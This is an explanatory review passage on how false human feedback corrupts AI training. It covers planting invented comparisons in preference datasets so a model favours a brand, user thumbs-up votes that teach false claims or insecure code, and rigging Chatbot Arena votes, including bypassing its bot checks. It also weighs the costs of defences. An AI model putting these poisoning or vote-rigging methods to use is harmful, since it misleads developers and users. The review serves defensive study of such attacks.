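Ju and colleagues repeated the comparison on 527 messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. Crowd workers had judged 31% of users' messages to the chatbot to be poor. The users hadn't labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as if its author had marked it as safe, as gaslight trolls do. The scoring filter still identified poor messages more accurately when it used the user's other messages.

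The filter probably succeeded here because its predictions came from a classifier that Dinan's team had already trained on correctly labelled data, including difficult abuse, so the trolls could not corrupt it. The test measured only how well the filter found poor messages, not whether a chatbot trained on the rest would improve. Messages that were merely off topic also counted as poor, and a safety classifier is not well suited to detecting those.

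An earlier experiment at JP Morgan had a similar advantage. In *Some people aren't worth listening to*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) simulated five users who corrected a program that sorted documents by subject. The program started with correct labels, then gave each user a trust score equal to the share of the user's labels that matched its own. After a trial period, it ignored users who scored 0.3 or less. It learned better than a program that accepted every user's corrections.

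That threshold suits a task with four subjects, where someone who answers at random matches the program about a quarter of the time. With only two possible labels, as in most preference data, a random user matches it half the time. If the program is right 70% of the time, a perfect user matches it only 70% of the time, and telling a perfect user from a random one takes many more labels.

### Planting comparisons in preference data

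SafetyMix deals with a classifier, and trolls supply half the data. Studies of preference data usually assume far fewer false labels but a much more capable attacker.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, assumed that an attacker could add invented comparisons to a public dataset before a developer downloaded it. The attacker wanted the developer's model to mention a certain company, organisation or group either favourably or unfavourably. They tested six names, such as Coca Cola and Pfizer, in two datasets. They added 3,500 comparisons to one dataset (1% of its size) and 2,000 to HH-RLHF's helpfulness data (just under 5%).

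The reward model, with 3 billion parameters, came to prefer the planted kind of reply to the original good ones in 80% to 95% of cases. The researchers then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model in three rounds. In each round, the language model wrote 32 drafts per prompt, the reward model picked one, and the language model was trained on that draft. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of final replies contained the wanted mention, with an upward trend, and 18 of 24 attacks met this standard. In ten of the twelve cases where the wanted mention was favourable, almost every reply contained it. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce.

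Picking from many drafts explains why a small bias grew so quickly. If only 5% of drafts contain the mention, the chance that at least one of 32 contains it is 81% (1 − 0.95³²), and a corrupted reward model will tend to score such a draft highest. The mention is then more common at the start of the next round.

The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons didn't change, so a routine check would have missed the problem. But users would notice a chatbot that brings up Coca Cola in nearly every conversation, and the researchers admit that the attack could be too aggressive. They didn't test an attack that affects only a few subjects, which would be more worrying.

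As a defence, the researchers propose using different data sources for the two stages of training. In the experiment, the planted replies also served as demonstrations for the language model. When the researchers had a clean reward model choose among the corrupted model's drafts, it rarely picked the planted kind of reply until most of the drafts were of that kind. Using separate sources is easy for a company that collects its own preference labels, but harder for a small team that relies on one public dataset.

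#### How few false labels are enough?

Other published tests have used smaller shares of false feedback. *SAFER* (2025) cites one in which flipping 0.3% of the preference labels was enough to manipulate a model. Several studies have found that a small amount of false preference data can weaken a model's safety training.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes results from the PoisonBench benchmark, in which the effect of poisoning had a log-linear relation to the share of poisoned data. If this means that the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, raising the share from 0.1% to 1% adds as much damage as raising it from 1% to 10%. Removing half of the false data would then help less than a developer might hope.

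An attacker's labels all bias a reward model in the same direction, often on a subject the rest of the data doesn't cover, so a reward model that tolerates random errors may not tolerate deliberate ones.

These results may not apply to today's assistants. *RLHFPoison* (2023) tested an attacker who flips labels to make a model write longer answers. Its stated limitations are that it used models of up to 13 billion parameters and assumed the attacker can see the whole dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using a smaller reward model didn't prevent their attack, and they guess that other models would behave similarly, but they didn't test larger ones.

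An attacker's access may matter more than the size of the attack. A contractor who rates answers for a company sees only the comparisons she is given, and she can't add replies unless her job includes writing them. The anonymous contractor who admitted choosing the worst answers on purpose had only this limited power. If the company also buys several labels for each pair, one rater decides the result only when the others are divided. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that preference labels affect a model less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do. An attacker who can't test the resulting model would therefore have only a partial idea of what her false labels had done.

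### What one user's votes can change

An ordinary user has even less access than a contractor and can only type messages and vote on the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough to teach a model something false. Their simulated attacker got the model to produce a false statement and gave it a thumbs-up. They mixed 200 of these examples with 1,800 ordinary ones, retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full set, and asked it questions without the attacker's prompts.

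One test used the false claim that an imaginary animal existed. When the model had to choose between this claim and a denial, it chose the claim 65% of the time, up from 5%. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Even 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones produced a rate of 73%. The researchers conclude that the number of false votes matters more than their share of the total. If so, a company can't rely on its millions of honest users to dilute the false votes.

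The model was much harder to mislead when it answered in its own words. With up to 2,000 planted examples, it reverted to what it had originally learned about both the animal and the news. With 5,000, half of the training data, it repeated the false claim about the animal in 16% of its answers. The exception was with insecure code, where after only 200 planted examples, 60% of the programs the model wrote contained the security flaw the attacker had voted for. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a tendency a model already has than to overturn facts it has learned.

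The result also depended on the training method. The researchers mainly used a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. With direct preference optimisation, they report 11% on the multiple-choice questions about the animal and 5% in open answers. They call these effects comparable, but 11% is far below 65%.

The ordinary feedback came from UltraFeedback and was about other subjects, so nobody in the simulation voted against the false claims. Honest users might do so on a popular subject, though perhaps not on an obscure one. Real companies may also combine votes with other reward signals and test each new model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The researchers had no access to such safeguards.

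The researchers contacted major providers and recommend auditing and filtering user feedback, but they did not test any defences. The obvious remedy is to limit how many votes from one account can enter the training data. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to contribute 200 votes. A developer could also leave out votes on replies that mostly repeat what the user told the model to say. Microsoft's Tay had a command that made it repeat users' words. Before releasing each new model, developers need to test it directly for rare but harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, because scores on the general knowledge test in this experiment barely changed.

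### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Unlike companies, Chatbot Arena makes its votes public. A visitor types a prompt and sees replies from two randomly chosen, anonymous models. The site reveals their names after the visitor votes. It combines the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, which it uses to score each model rather than each answer, and ranks the models. By October 2024 it had collected about 2 million votes.

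A high rank is good publicity, so a company or its fans have a reason to cheat. To do so, they would have to recognise replies from the model they want to promote. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities could tell with over 95% accuracy whether a given model had written a reply, for most of the models they tested. They then simulated dishonest voting on top of 1.7 million real votes.

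| Simulated change in rank | Dishonest votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|
| From fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| From fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The numbers in the last column are so much larger because the attacker had to wait for the right model to appear. Low-ranked models were easier to move, partly because they had fewer genuine votes.

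Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker doesn't have to wait for the target model to appear in a comparison. The ranking formula fits all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. In their simulation, 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about ten places when the attacker voted on every pair, and by about four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included it. According to the paper's summary, hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but gains as large as ten places took far more.

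Careless voters can also distort the ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in a public set of 55,000 with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five places and one didn't move. When the 10% came from dishonest voters instead, all three rose.

#### What the operators changed

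Two of the research teams told the site's operators about the problem in August and September 2024. The site already had protection against bots, limits on voting, a check for unusual voters, and a filter that discarded votes when a reply revealed the model's name. In October 2024 Zhao and colleagues got past the bot protection with a program that entered 100 prompts on the live site and voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking. By January 2025 the operators were adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test to tell people from programs, although Zhao's team lists reCAPTCHA among the measures it had already bypassed.

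At that time the operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is somewhat reassuring, but a successful attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that the site told companies when testing of their models began and what aliases the models had. This may make manipulation easier.

#### From a ranking to a training set

The site has published some of these votes, and researchers use them to build reward models. Wen's team, for example, used Chatbot Arena votes in its study of misleading answers. A campaign to promote one model would therefore leave false preference labels in the data. A reward model trained on them could learn to favour the promoted model's style, even though it wouldn't see that model's name.

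One percent of the 55,000 published votes is 550, which is within the range of the poisoning experiments. But the dishonest votes in the Arena simulations covered many subjects, whereas the poisoning attacks targeted a single claim or name. None of the simulations trained a reward model on the rigged votes, so it is unclear how much harm those votes would do.

### What the defences cost

Each of the main defences makes false feedback more expensive, and each can remove honest feedback too.

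| Defence | Cost to the developer | Honest people it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each user's history | Storing who gave each label, and collecting many labels from each person | People with unusual tastes |
| Identity checks | Fewer participants | People who want to stay anonymous |
| Limits on one user's influence | Less data from the most active users | Enthusiasts and experts |
| Training methods that resist false labels | Extra computing and tuning | Anyone in a small minority |

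**Identity checks and limits** work best together. The Google-led study of Chatbot Arena estimated the cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where *N* is the number of actions, *m* is the number allowed per account, and the last term is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the model. Without defences, only that last term matters, and the researchers put it at $440. Suppose the site allows 100 prompts per account. The 18,000 prompts needed to lift a model from fifth to fourth would then take 180 accounts. If accounts are free, the limit adds almost nothing to the bill. If each needs a verified phone number that costs $10, it adds $1,800.

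A rule that discards votes on repeated prompts looks much stronger. The researchers estimated that the attacker would then have to pay about $2.20 per prompt, or $39,600 for the same change in rank. That estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues found that their own method of recognising models still worked on new prompts.

Limits also discard real effort. With a limit of 20 rewards or punishments per person, Cobot would have ignored 574 of the 594 that its most devoted user gave. That might have been an improvement for a chatbot in a public chat room, but it would be a serious loss for a volunteer project in which a few people do most of the careful work.

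User history is inexpensive to use if people log in anyway, but using it requires a reliable idea of normal behaviour. The Google-led study tested whether a voter's choices fitted the pattern of past votes, and set the test to flag 1% of ordinary voters by mistake. With 10,000 honest voters and 20 dishonest ones, it would flag about 100 honest people and at most 20 attackers. The test caught attackers who voted at random on the models they didn't care about, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed these attackers too, but it misinformed everyone else.

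Min and colleagues had similar trouble detecting their attacker. When he cast about 20% of his votes normally, the same kind of test detected him only 20% of the time, and he kept most of his gain.

Zhao and colleagues show why honest people fail such checks. They gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions. The students agreed so little that a filter looking for disagreement could have classed any of them as careless. The researchers suggest instead comparing people's overall rankings of models, which tend to agree more than single votes do, or asking voters for a reason, which takes more of everyone's time.

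**Resistant training methods** can be used without knowing who voted. The simplest one that Min and colleagues tested discards any vote against a strong favourite. If past votes give model A a 75% chance of beating model B, a strict version discards every later vote for B. This would remove a quarter of honest votes and make A's lead look unanimous. The attacker still gained six or seven places.

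*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) describes a gentler approach. When a label fits badly, the reward model can add a correction to the gap between the two rewards, but each correction is penalized. In effect, this caps how hard a single label can push the gap. In the rice example, where one in ten careful raters prefers the longer answer, an ordinary reward model settles at a gap of 2.20. If the cap is half of the largest possible push, the gap settles at 2.83, as if 94% of raters had chosen the short answer instead of 90%, because the method treats part of the honest minority's feedback as error.

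The researchers prove that their method recovers the true rewards under certain conditions, one of which is that the share of false labels keeps shrinking as the dataset grows. Trolls who make up a steady 1% of users would violate that condition. Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed using medians for raters with a stake in the outcome. Their approach doesn't require the share of false labels to shrink, but it does require many labels from each person.

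Comparing people with their own earlier answers avoids penalizing honest minorities, but it is little use against deliberately false feedback, because someone who votes for the same false claim every time is consistent. To distinguish that person from a sincere dissenter, a developer needs evidence beyond the votes, such as gold questions, a classifier trained on trusted labels, or a person who reads what the flagged users wrote.
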